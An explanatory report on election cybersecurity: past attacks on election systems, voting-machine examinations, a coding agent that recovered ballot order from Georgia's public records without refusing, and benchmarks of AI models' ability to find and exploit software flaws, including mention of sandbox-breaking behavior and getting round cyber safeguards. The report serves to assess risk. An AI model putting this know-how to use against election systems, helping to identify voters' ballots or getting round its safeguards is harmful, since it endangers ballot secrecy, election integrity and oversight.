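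The attackers wanted people to see this attack, so it was easy to notice. It is weaker evidence about the rest of Arizona's systems, although the office says it verified that the attackers had reached no sensitive information. In its fiscal year 2027 budget request, the office described parts of its technology as "fragile, decades-old, in-house code" and said that some critical systems depended on a single contractor.

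### The 2026 midterms

A week before the midterms, hackers targeted the Federal Election Commission, which collects campaign finance reports. Silverman (2026), in *Federal Elections Commission Offline After Hacking Attempt*, reports that the commission temporarily shut down its online services, which stopped campaigns from electronically filing their last spending disclosures before the vote. The commission did not say whether the hackers had gained access. It doesn't run polling places or count ballots, so the attack affected what voters could learn about campaign money but not voting itself.

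On Election Day, November 3, a state election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services and five spikes in traffic to its map of ballot drop boxes (DiMolfetta, *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*, 2026). The same day, Washington's secretary of state, Steve Hobbs, described a similar attack, in which a sharp rise in traffic took his state's drop-box map offline for a time (KIRO 7, *WA midterm election 2026*, 2026). The two reports may describe the same office.

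An outage like this can delay some voters, since most of Washington's voters return their ballots through drop boxes, but it cannot change a ballot. Late mail did more measurable harm there. About 20,000 votes in the August primary arrived too late to be counted. KIRO 7 attributes the late arrivals to problems at the Postal Service.

Other reports from the day describe few serious problems. Fifield and Elkind (2026), in *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized*, found voting mostly routine. A bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at one Ohio polling place, and equipment faults in New York and Florida, which involved no attacker, led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*.

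These are all early accounts, and no official review of the midterms appears to have come out by early December. According to CSIS, US intelligence agencies prepared a report on any evidence of foreign interference within 45 days of past elections, so the midterm report would be due around December 18. The agencies may miss that date. In July, House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) complained that the agencies were breaking several laws on election reporting, including one that requires a threat assessment at least 180 days before a federal election.

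An Election Day without visible problems is fairly good evidence that no attack caused widespread disruption, but much weaker evidence that no data was stolen. Britain's Electoral Commission took 14 months to notice its intruders, and a similar breach of an American registration database in the summer of 2026 might not be discovered until late 2027.

### Vote counting

Investigators have searched several times for altered vote totals in American elections and found none. In their assessment of the 2020 election, US intelligence agencies found no sign that a foreign actor had tried to alter any technical part of the voting process, from registration to the reporting of results. As Bower and colleagues describe, the agencies did find break-ins at state and local government networks before Election Day, but judged that the intruders did not intend to alter election processes.

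After the 2024 election, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said the agency had seen no evidence of malicious activity affecting the security or integrity of election infrastructure (Good Morning America, 2024). She made the statement before states had finished their canvasses.

J. Alex Halderman, a University of Michigan computer scientist who has spent two decades demonstrating weaknesses in voting machines, told Tuquero (2026), in *Fact-checking Mullin’s claim that foreign adversaries can access voting machines*, that there is no evidence anyone has ever used such weaknesses to attack a real US election. Mojave Research found serious flaws in voting systems that Puerto Rico had used in 2024, but no sign that anyone had exploited them or changed votes. This finding is preliminary, because the company had wanted another six months to a year to study the data. Its executives say that some people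 close to the White House were unhappy with the result.

Insiders have gotten closer to counting equipment than any known foreign hacker. In May 2021, the clerk of Mesa County, Colorado, let an outsider copy the hard drive of the county's election management system. State officials learned of it in August, after passwords for the equipment appeared online. The copying changed no votes, but it gave outsiders software they could study for weaknesses.

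One of the few accounts of someone altering totals during a count comes from South Africa's 1994 election. Peter Harris, a senior official in that election, later wrote that an intruder had got into the computer adding up the national results and raised the totals of three parties. Officials noticed a discrepancy, stopped relying on the computer and added up the results by hand, which they could do because the paper ballots and local tallies did not depend on the computer.

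The evidence about Venezuela is less clear. A CIA memo of June 2026 summarises reporting that Venezuelan officials had a sustained interest in manipulating their own country's electronic voting, and probably some ability to do it. But according to Bower and colleagues, the reporting "did not definitively confirm" that they had ever carried out large-scale electronic fraud. If they did, they were insiders with control over the election, which a hacker abroad would not have.

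The lack of known tampering with American vote totals is better evidence that none occurred than a lack of reported data theft would be, because tampering is easier to detect. Altered totals would not match the paper ballots, and officials have found and corrected ordinary counting errors through such mismatches, whereas a thief who copies a voter list leaves only log entries. The evidence is weaker for the many past contests that had weak audits or no paper ballots.

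| Date | Target | Known effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | South Africa's national vote totals | Inflated totals for three parties, which officials corrected | Officials noticed a discrepancy |
| May 2014 | Ukraine's results system | Outage and a false result | The outage, then checks by staff |
| June–July 2016 | Illinois registration database | Copied records of 200,000 to 500,000 voters | The system slowed down |
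| May 2021 | Mesa County's election management system | Copied software | Passwords appeared online |
| August 2021–October 2022 | UK Electoral Commission | Exposed data on about 40 million people | Suspicious logins |
| June 2025 | Arizona's candidate portal | Replaced photographs | State staff detected the breach |
| October 2026 | Federal Election Commission's filing system | Outage | The commission took its services offline |
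| November 2026 | Washington's drop-box map | Brief outage | A surge in traffic |

### What attackers chose

Most of the outside attackers in this record targeted online systems. Databases and websites are easier to reach than ballot scanners, and voter data is useful to a foreign intelligence service whether or not it wants to affect an election. Defacing a website also gets attention with little effort. These reasons could explain the pattern even if counting equipment were poorly protected, so we can't infer from the record how hard that equipment would be to attack.

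The public accounts do not attribute any of these attacks to an AI agent, and most happened before agents were capable of much. Several needed only modest skill. For example, Britain's data protection regulator found that the Electoral Commission had not installed available security updates. AI agents have since broken into other kinds of targets, and they could make such attacks easier and more frequent. The past decade is therefore a better guide to which targets attract attackers than to how many attacks to expect.

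### Fewer people watching

Much of what officials know about attacks on elections comes from shared monitoring. The Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), run by the Center for Internet Security, collected reports from election offices and passed on warnings. If one office reported a suspicious internet address, others could block it and search their own logs for earlier visits, which could reveal an intrusion they had missed.

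On Election Day 2024 the centre supported about 1,300 participants and received roughly 50 reports, more than half of them about scanning or password guessing, according to the Center for Internet Security's *2024 was the Most Cyber-Secure Election to Date* (2024). The Center for Internet Security's services cover only the everyday administrative networks of election offices, not the technology that counts votes (*Election Security Tools & Resources*), so a lack of alerts is not direct evidence that the counting equipment was safe.

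The federal government cut its funding for the EI-ISAC in early 2025, and the centre now works through paid membership and reaches fewer offices. In a September 2026 letter published by Senator Padilla's office (2026), two Democratic members of Congress complained that CISA had still not given the centre any of the more than $39.6 million Congress had appropriated. They warned that poorer offices were not getting threat information.

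CISA's own monitoring shrank along with its workforce. The chair of the EI-ISAC said in Bloomberg Government's *US Elections Face Security Test as DHS Cuts Local Support* (2025) that by November 2025 the agency had given up the Election Day situation room where it shared threat information with states. OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025) reports that CISA was largely absent from that month's elections in several states. The New York Times expected it to be largely absent from the midterms too, in a report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

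States have replaced some of this help. Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, told NOTUS that his state had found substitutes for almost all the lost services, and that states are far better prepared than they were in 2016. But he said intelligence briefings are very hard to replace. Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said his state had 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in 2026.

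According to Landers, CISA still offered states security assessments on a call in August 2026. The agency acknowledged on the call that foreign actors were trying to influence the elections but gave no specifics. KVIA reported that a joint election security group of the National Security Agency and Cyber Command was still dormant in April 2026, although both agencies said they had other ways to track foreign threats.

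These cuts make it hard to compare 2026 with earlier years. If attacks doubled while the chance of someone noticing and reporting each one fell by half, the number of recorded attacks would stay the same. The cuts also affect records of some attacks more than others, because anyone can see that a website has been defaced or taken offline, but officials may need outside help to find a quiet data theft, link similar intrusions in several states or work out which government was responsible. Small offices that cannot pay for membership or private monitoring are probably the most likely to miss an intruder.

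## Hands-on security examinations of voting equipment

Laboratory examinations are better evidence of how well ballot scanners and marking devices would withstand an attacker than the record of past attacks. Specialists obtain a voting machine or its software and look for ways to make it work incorrectly. They usually start with access that a real attacker would first have to gain, so they learn a lot about the machine but much less about how likely an attack is.

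California ran the best-known early examination in 2007. Debra Bowen, then secretary of state, commissioned teams led by University of California researchers to test systems from three manufacturers. The teams had the machines, manuals and source code, and within weeks they found serious flaws in all three systems. Halderman, who took part, says the review found ways to infect Diebold machines with vote-stealing software. Bowen withdrew approval of the systems and reapproved them only under tighter conditions. Manufacturers and county officials objected that the teams had ignored the locks, seals and staff that protect machines in a real election. Georgia used the same Diebold models statewide until the end of 2019 and, according to Halderman, never fixed the flaws.

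### Georgia's ballot-marking devices

Georgia then bought a system from Dominion Voting Systems in which nearly everyone who votes in person uses a ballot-marking device. A group of voters was already suing the state over its equipment, and in September 2020 a federal court let their experts test the new device. Halderman and Drew Springall of Auburn University received one marking device and one precinct scanner, both set up as for a Georgia election, along with the access cards and passwords that poll workers use. They spent about 12 person-weeks on the tests, under continuous video monitoring.

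The examiners found weaknesses in nearly every part of the device that an attacker could reach. The device did not properly check who was using it, so an attacker could forge the cards that identify technicians, poll workers and voters. It relied on its own software to confirm that the software was genuine, and someone with access could rewrite its logs. Its operating system had received no security updates since 2015.

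The most serious flaw was in how the device loads the ballot files that county staff copy to it from the election management system. An attacker who controlled the management system could use the files to put malicious software on every marking device in the county, without going near any of them.

Such software could change votes in two ways. Each printed ballot carries a barcode, which the scanner counts, and a list of the voter's choices in ordinary text. If the software changed only the barcode, the text would still show the voter's real choices, and checking the ballots by hand could reveal the fraud. If it changed both, every record of the vote would be wrong in the same way, and few voters read the printout closely enough to notice.

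The study did not show that anyone had ever done this. The court's equipment held no data from past elections, so it could not have contained traces of a real attack. The researchers also did not test how hard it would be to get into a real county's management system, where the most serious attack starts. Halderman thinks many of the flaws also affect the same device when it is set up to record votes electronically, as it is in some places, but the researchers had no access to one configured that way. He also expects similar problems in other manufacturers' equipment, which is plausible, but a study of one company's device cannot establish it.

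### What CISA confirmed

The report stayed under seal for almost two years. In February 2022 the court allowed the researchers to share it with CISA, which published an advisory that June. According to CBS News, CISA had never before used its programme for disclosing software flaws to examine voting machines.

CISA's *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X* lists nine flaws and says election offices should address them as soon as possible, though CISA has no evidence that anyone has exploited them in an election. To exploit them, an attacker would need physical access to a device, access to the election management system, or a way to change files before staff load them. CISA recommended locks and seals, keeping the equipment off outside networks, thorough testing before and after elections, and audits that check the text on the ballots rather than the barcode. It noted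 that many of these measures were already standard practice.

Both sides of the later argument have cited the advisory. Brumback (2022), in *Voting software in some states is vulnerable to hacking*, quotes CISA official Brandon Wales as saying that states' standard procedures would detect any exploitation of the flaws and in many cases prevent it. She also notes that the advisory urges states to do more, which suggests CISA did not think all of them were following those procedures.

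### The dispute over physical safeguards

In March 2022 Dominion hired MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, to respond to the Georgia report. MITRE's reviewers had neither the voting equipment nor the working attacks, so they accepted that the attacks worked in a laboratory and asked whether anyone could carry them out in a real election. They divided each attack into steps, rated how hard each step was and how long it would take, and judged whether the whole attack was feasible.

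MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) found all six attacks "operationally infeasible". Five would affect one device at a time and change too few votes to matter. MITRE rated the sixth, which goes through the election management system, as easy to spread to many devices. But MITRE thought an attacker would struggle to obtain the software and test equipment, and to tamper with the management system without staff noticing. MITRE also relied on risk-limiting audits, which check a sample of paper ballots and cap the chance that a wrong outcome stands. These could detect changes to the barcodes.

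MITRE states in a footnote that its conclusion assumes "strict and effective controlled access" to Dominion's hardware and software. Halderman replied that this assumption was already false. After the 2020 election, officials in Coffee County, Georgia, let outsiders copy the county's voting software. Skoglund (2022), who examined the evidence as an expert in the lawsuit, found that the copies covered the election management system, the marking devices, a central scanner and the media used to program precinct scanners. By June 2021 the material had reached at least ten people in seven or more organisations. On two days in January 2021, the election director also gave two visitors more than 13 hours with the equipment.

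MITRE rated getting the software as one of the hardest steps, but people outside the government had done it about 18 months before MITRE published its report. Much of the detail came out only later, through the lawsuit. In June 2023, more than 25 security experts asked MITRE to withdraw the report.

Georgia's officials sided with MITRE. *Setting the Election Security Record Straight* (2023), an open letter to legislators from Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger, called the risks "theoretical and imaginary". Raffensperger wrote that the researchers had spent three months with the equipment in a laboratory, whereas real attackers would face locks, cameras and criminal penalties. He thought it absurd that a team could break into 2,700 precincts and tamper with 35,000 pieces of equipment unnoticed. This is a good answer to attacks that require a visit to each machine, but it does not address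 an attack through the management system, which can be carried out without those visits.

Halderman and MITRE are closer than their wording suggests. Halderman told Brumback that, for the most part, the flaws were not ones that "someone who walks in off the street" could easily exploit. He worried about foreign governments and election insiders. MITRE wrote that an attacker might find it difficult to get the software or equipment "without the help of an insider or intruder". They disagree mainly about how often access controls fail.

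Coffee County settles only part of that disagreement. Controls failed badly in one of Georgia's 159 counties, and because the whole state used the same software, copies of it made there let people study every county's equipment. Compromising a single county might be enough to change a local result, but an attacker who wanted to change a statewide one would still have to get malicious files into the management systems of enough other counties, or into some central point that supplies them, and no one has shown that this would be practical.

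MITRE's argument from audits also has two weaknesses. Halderman and Springall noted that Georgia required a risk-limiting audit of only one contest every two years, so most contests had no such check. No audit of the printed ballots would reveal a change made to both the barcode and the text.

### Puerto Rico's system

In 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked Mojave Research, a small security company, to copy a Puerto Rico voting system that officials had used in a real election. The copying was to be done without the manufacturer's supervision. A team of roughly ten then spent about six weeks analyzing the system, and the company's executives presented the results at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2026.

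Defense One reports that the team identified at least 12 flaws of high or critical severity in commercial software installed on the system and showed that five of them could be exploited. None of the flaws was new, and the software's makers had already published fixes, in some cases well before Puerto Rico's 2024 election. Mojave also found mistakes in how the system was built and set up, including reused passwords, disabled firewalls and weak encryption. Active cellular modems opened further routes into software that was supposed to be isolated.

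These failings are more ordinary than the ones in Georgia. Halderman and Springall needed expertise and time to find the flaws in Dominion's own software. To exploit a published flaw in a common commercial program, an attacker mostly needs to know which version is installed. The modems are a bigger concern for anyone who relies on voting equipment being offline, although the presence of a modem that offers a route in doesn't prove that an outsider could have used it to change votes.

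The findings come from one system, made by one company and used in one jurisdiction. A severity rating describes how dangerous a flaw can be in general, but an attacker may be unable to reach a flaw rated critical on a particular machine. This caveat applies to the flaws that Mojave identified but did not demonstrate. Manbir Gulati, Mojave's chief technology officer, suspects that other manufacturers have the same problems, but Mojave has not examined enough of their equipment to know.

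The government has not published Mojave's roughly 100-page report, so outside experts cannot check the details. According to the Miami Herald, Mojave had recommended an emergency plan that would force states to update their software immediately. Liberty Vote, which bought Dominion's election business in 2025, said it had not received the report and could not comment. Gulati said Liberty Vote had told Mojave it planned no changes before the November 2026 election.

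People can easily overlook Mojave's conclusion that it had found no altered votes when they argue about politics. *Voting Machines Have Real Security Issues*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes researchers' concern that people will use real flaws to support false claims of a stolen election.

### Ballot secrecy and a coding agent

None of these examinations relied on an AI agent for the technical work. In 2026, Max Springer, a Princeton researcher with a doctorate in applied mathematics, tried using an agent on a flaw in Dominion's scanners. He had no background in security and had never been to Georgia.

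The flaw affects ballot secrecy. Georgia releases cast-vote records on request, partly so that outsiders can check the count. The scanners are supposed to shuffle these records to hide the order in which people voted. In 2022 a team that included Halderman reported that the shuffle could be reversed. Someone who knows the order of the ballots may be able to work out who cast each one. The flaw does not let anyone change a vote, and Fortune's *AI could exploit a flaw in Georgia's voting equipment* (2026) makes clear that it casts no doubt on the results.

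Springer reports in *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* that he gave the 2022 paper and public records to a commercially available coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. Access cost $20, and the work took a few hours. The agent recovered the order of 1.52 million ballots from Georgia's May 2026 primary. These were 98.9 percent of the in-person ballots in the counties where the method worked, which were 114 of the 139 he examined. He never touched a voting machine or broke into a network, and the agent never refused or raised a concern.

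Recovering the order alone does not reveal how most people voted. Using only the first set of public files, Springer could tie about 1 percent of early in-person voters to a single ballot, because no other ballot could have been theirs. He obtained further public records for two voting sites. In Heard County, which is small and rural, he reports matching most of the 650 early voters to a specific ballot and narrowing the rest to two ballots each. He reports similar results for 1,860 voters at a busier site in Cherokee County. The Atlanta newspaper AJC puts the total at more than 2,200 people identified "with fair certainty".

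The accuracy of those matches is open to dispute. Springer could not check them against an official record of who cast which ballot, because no such record exists. They also depend on the assumption that people scan their ballots in roughly the order they arrive. Gabriel Sterling, an official in the Georgia secretary of state's office, said that pairing a voter with a ballot still involved a fair amount of guessing. MITRE had raised the same difficulty in 2022 about a related claim in the Georgia report. Voters check in at several stations and take different amounts of time to vote, and a polling place may have more than one scanner.

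The objection applies much more to the matches at the two sites than to the recovered order, which does not depend on how voters behaved. Even an uncertain match can harm voters. An employer or relative who wants to pressure someone may act on a probable match, and voters who believe that others can find out how they voted may feel pressure even if the match is wrong. Paper ballots and audits cannot remedy this, because the votes are correct and the harm is that someone else knows them.

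Georgia's secretary of state's office responded by telling counties to take down some of the public data that Springer had used, but left the software unchanged. Sterling said the new instructions should make matching impossible. They may protect later elections if every county complies, but they do not affect records that people have already downloaded. Withholding records also makes it harder for outsiders to check a count.

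Other places are less exposed than Georgia. According to Springer, 21 states use the affected scanners. But Mark Lindeman of Verified Voting, which studies election technology, told the Associated Press that many jurisdictions have installed the corrected software and that some states do not release the necessary records. Georgia is the only state that uses the system statewide, and its open-records law has given the public access to the key documents.

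In Springer's judgement, a trained programmer would once have needed weeks to months to turn such a paper into working code. He ran no comparison with people working without AI, so the study cannot measure uplift the way a controlled trial can. It does show that someone outside the field could do the work on real election data at almost no cost.

### Why fixes arrive slowly

Dominion's corrected scanner software also addresses several of the flaws in the marking devices. It entered federal testing in October 2022, and the EAC certified it in March 2023. More than three years later, Georgia was still running the old version in the primary that Springer studied.

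Certification explains part of such delays. An election office generally cannot install a new version of its voting software until the responsible authorities approve it. Many offices also freeze their systems before an election, as CIS's *Patching and Vulnerability Management* notes. According to passages from CISA's 2026 retrospective report quoted by Peter Navarro, these freezes can last weeks or months, and state law sometimes requires them. Known flaws therefore "persist for months or years" on systems in use.

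Freezes are sensible because a faulty update just before an election could stop voting in a whole state, which may be more likely than an attack on the flaw the update was meant to fix. Raffensperger wrote in 2023 that no state or county had yet used Dominion's new version in a major election, and that his staff had found it incompatible with Georgia's electronic pollbooks. Updates can also create weaknesses. CISA found that an earlier upgrade, carried out as the manufacturer instructed, could make the marking devices easier to tamper with.

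Cost is a separate obstacle, and keeping equipment offline adds to it because technicians have to update each machine in person. Georgia has tens of thousands of touchscreens and thousands of scanners, and officials put the cost of installing the update at $15 million. A larger upgrade to remove the barcodes from ballots would have cost an estimated $66 million. According to AJC, the legislature paid for neither, and in 2026 the secretary of state's office did not ask for the money. When a member of the State Election Board proposed forcing an update before the midterms, the office replied that counties were already building their ballots and that it was too late.

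Certification does not reliably catch these flaws. Federally accredited laboratories had tested the Georgia device repeatedly, and the EAC and several states had approved it. Halderman reports that, according to the EAC, none of the flaws he and Springall found violated the certification requirements. EAC (2022) said testing under its newer guidelines would include penetration testing.

State examinations can be much shorter than the Georgia study. *Voting System Examination of Dominion Voting Systems Democracy Suite 5.5* (Mechler, 2019) describes a two-day examination for Texas that covered a whole suite of equipment. Texas still refused to certify the system, so a short examination can reveal enough problems to reject a product. It is much less likely to uncover the kind of flaw that took two specialists 12 person-weeks to find.

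Manufacturers have also been slow to let outsiders examine their equipment. Free Speech For People, summarising CISA's 2026 report, blames weaknesses partly on vendors' lack of transparency and reluctance to deal with threats. The radio station KJLH quotes the same report's call for vendors and local offices to acknowledge incidents openly. When the Georgia report became public in June 2023, neither Halderman nor, as far as he knew, CISA had been able to test Dominion's corrected software.

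In September 2023 three other manufacturers, Election Systems & Software, Hart InterCivic and Unisyn, let vetted researchers test equipment that was not yet in use. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's group for sharing threat information, organised the pilot and held it at MITRE's election laboratory. New equipment may be better protected than the machines counties already own, so such tests cannot replace examinations of systems in the field.

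Hands-on security examinations of voting equipment are rare. Halderman described the Georgia study as the first comprehensive independent examination of a widely used American voting machine in more than ten years. Mannix and Clark report that nobody acted on the political appointees' request that CISA secretly hack a voting machine. TrustTheVote (2022), a project that develops open-source election technology, says that every independent review in the previous 15 years had found fundamental weaknesses. The reported findings are consistent, but they come from a small number of reviews, most of them old.

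Halderman wants regulators to withdraw approval from vulnerable versions once a fix is available, which would give states a strong reason to update. It would also leave a state that had not paid for the update without approved equipment, possibly close to an election.

### Access and skill

The chance that someone succeeds in tampering with a voting machine can be written, very roughly, as a × s, where a is the chance of getting the necessary access and s is the chance that the attack works once they have it. Published flaws that stay open for years push s up for any skilled attacker. Suppose s is already 0.9. An AI agent that never failed would raise the total risk by only about a ninth, whereas doubling a would double the risk. (These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Nobody has measured either quantity.)

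For equipment like Georgia's or Puerto Rico's, finding new flaws is not a capable attacker's main obstacle. If the published flaws still work, a model that scores higher on benchmarks of unknown flaws may add little danger. Getting to the equipment is often harder, and it can depend on a locked door or a cooperative official, which software tests don't measure. The ballot-secrecy study is the exception. The necessary records were public, so *a* was already close to 1 and an easily gained increase in skill was enough.

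Skill at intrusion can also give an attacker some of the necessary access if a management system is reachable from an office network or if staff carry files to it from an infected computer. CISA's testers found such connections, so the need for physical access is not always the barrier that officials intend.

The calculation also changes for people who have access but little technical ability. Their s may be close to zero, and an AI agent could raise it many times over. The officials in Coffee County, for example, could let people into the election office, but they needed outside technicians to copy the software.

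## Tests of finding and exploiting software flaws

Tests of single cyber skills measure something close to *s*, the chance that an attack works once the attacker has access. The tester provides that access by giving the model a copy of a program and the tools to run it. Most of these tests measure discovery or exploitation. Discovery is finding a software flaw that an attacker could misuse. Exploitation is using a known flaw to do something an attacker wants, such as reading protected files or running commands on someone else's machine. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats the two skills separately because recent models have improved much more clearly at exploitation than at discovery.

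### Puzzle challenges

A common early test was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four professional-level competitions, which a model attempts from a command line. Anthropic ran 35 of the challenges ten times each on its model Claude Mythos Preview, and the model solved all of them every time, according to its April 2026 system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. Cybench is now saturated, meaning that strong models score too close to the maximum for their scores to show which is better.

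Scores on such sets also depend on how many attempts a model is allowed. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports how often a model solves its challenges in a single attempt. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with p = 0.2 on every challenge would score 20 percent by the first method and 93 percent by the second. The second method is realistic for an attacker who has a private copy of the software and can keep trying, but less so for an attack on a state's registration website, where failed attempts leave entries in the logs.

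### Real flaws in open-source programs

*CyberGym* (2025) introduced a much larger test, built from 1,507 real flaws in 188 open-source software projects. The model receives the source code and a short description of a flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. The input counts only if it crashes the flawed version of the program but not the repaired version.

The best systems scored about 20 percent on CyberGym in 2025. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview scored 83 percent with one attempt per flaw, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67 percent. Some of the remaining failures are due to faults in the test. Epoch AI estimates that about 5 percent of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated. By September Anthropic had dropped the test from its system cards. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., 2026) extends the test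 to the whole cycle of finding, triggering and repairing a flaw, using 920 flaws in 139 projects.

Anthropic also has its own discovery test, CVE Rediscovery, which covers 1,829 previously published flaws. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, found 89.6 percent of them. Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3 percent with its safeguards switched off. The newer Mythos model therefore missed a little more than half as many flaws as Opus.

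A model may have read about a published flaw during training, in which case its score would partly measure memory. Researchers call this contamination. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reduced it by including flaws that its researchers had disclosed only privately and that had no public description or fix when the tests ran. The paper compared these results with results on 209 flaws that were already public.

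### From a flaw to control of a program

Crashing a program falls far short of controlling it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that Anthropic was most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to build on the flaws it found and combine the pieces into complete attacks. Newer tests therefore score how far a model gets toward a complete attack.

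ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix. It can earn up to 16 marks, for steps ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any command, with the usual protections switched on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an average of 11.8 marks, or 12.6 when the testing software prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early. Across both setups, the model reached full control in 222 of 410 runs.

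Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. The two companies' figures are not fairly comparable, because developers can use different testing software and count attempts differently. But if a leading model can get a perfect score, ExploitBench is also close to saturation, only months after its publication in May.

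The ExploitBench set-up resembles a real situation in elections. Someone who studies a published patch can often work out which flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw in systems that have not installed the patch. Certified voting systems can go without such patches for months or years. Epoch AI concluded in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can exploit this gap between a patch's release and its installation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI research on software flaws, cites the study.

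In a test based on Firefox 147, an old version of the browser, Anthropic gives a model 50 groups of known crashes and asks it to build an exploit that reads and copies a secret. The test leaves out some of the browser's protections. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts (98 percent), and Opus 5 in 131. These success rates are not the share of flaws that a model can exploit. When Anthropic looked at Mythos Preview's attempts in April, it found that nearly all the successful ones relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from.

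*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers far more software, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and must extend it into a working exploit. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4 percent, according to Android Central. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that 60 to 70 percent of the flaws are probably exploitable when standard protections are off. If that estimate applies to OpenAI's run, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on roughly two-thirds of the exploitable flaws. In Anthropic's version, which has 869 flaws, the model that took the test also judges whether each exploit used the intended flaw, which is a weaker check than an independent one.

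Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test gives the model the least help. It uses about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, chosen because testers already knew of inputs that caused crashes there. The model receives a fully updated program and no hint about what is wrong with it. Mythos 5.1 found at least a basic flaw in 78.7 percent of trials, about the same as Mythos 5 (80.0 percent) and Opus 5 (79.4 percent). But it achieved the highest grade, taking over the program's flow of instructions, on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. Discovery had levelled off on this test while exploitation kept improving. Those 17 targets are still only about 2 percent of the total, far below the scores on tests where the model starts from a known flaw.

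| Test | Number of tasks | What the model is given | What counts as success | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 puzzles, 35 of them used | A target and a command line | Finding the flag | Mythos Preview: 100% |
| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws | Source code and a description | Triggering the flaw | Mythos Preview: 83% |
| CVE Rediscovery | 1,829 published flaws | Software containing the flaw | Finding the flaw again | Mythos 5.2: 89.6% |
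| ExploitBench | 41 flaws | Flawed program and its repair | Up to 16 marks | Mythos 5.1: full control in 54% of runs; GPT-6 Astra: 100% |
| Firefox 147 | 50 groups of crashes | Known crashes and part of the browser | Reading and copying a secret | Mythos 5.1: 98% |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws | Source code and a triggering input | Reading a secret through that flaw | GPT-6 Astra: 42.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz | About 830 starting points | Updated program, no hints | Five grades, from crash to control | Mythos 5.1: some flaw in 78.7% of trials, top grade on 17 targets |

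Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index to see how unusual Mythos Preview was. The index put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, so the index is weak evidence about how well it finds them.

### How developers rate their models

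OpenAI and Anthropic use such results to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

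Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two risk tiers, for models that give meaningful help with known techniques but still need people to complete large operations. It said the model was getting closer to the upper tier but had not yet shown any new offensive capability. The two companies define their risk levels differently, so the ratings don't show that OpenAI's model is more dangerous. The ratings are also a poor guide to the risk to elections, because CISA's human testers took over some state and local networks within hours or days, and a model far below OpenAI's Critical level might be able to do the same to a poorly protected office.

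Developers usually measure these abilities with safeguards off, but most users get a weaker version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model answers it. Anthropic describes getting around its safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra to defensive work at first and blocked the creation of exploits. Users of open-weight models control the software and can remove any safeguards, so these models' scores without safeguards matter more for estimating what an ordinary criminal could do.

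### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

A benchmark made of old flaws can't measure how many unknown ones a model would find. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but set up Project Glasswing to give companies and open-source developers access so they can find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers find them. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

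Outsiders could check little of this at first, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic withheld the details. Later evidence supports the general claim. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations and found that the total was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. It is unclear how much of this increase is due to the new model, because the organisations were also spending much more on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as widely.

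Results differed between Firefox and curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, and a Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery results. In curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools.

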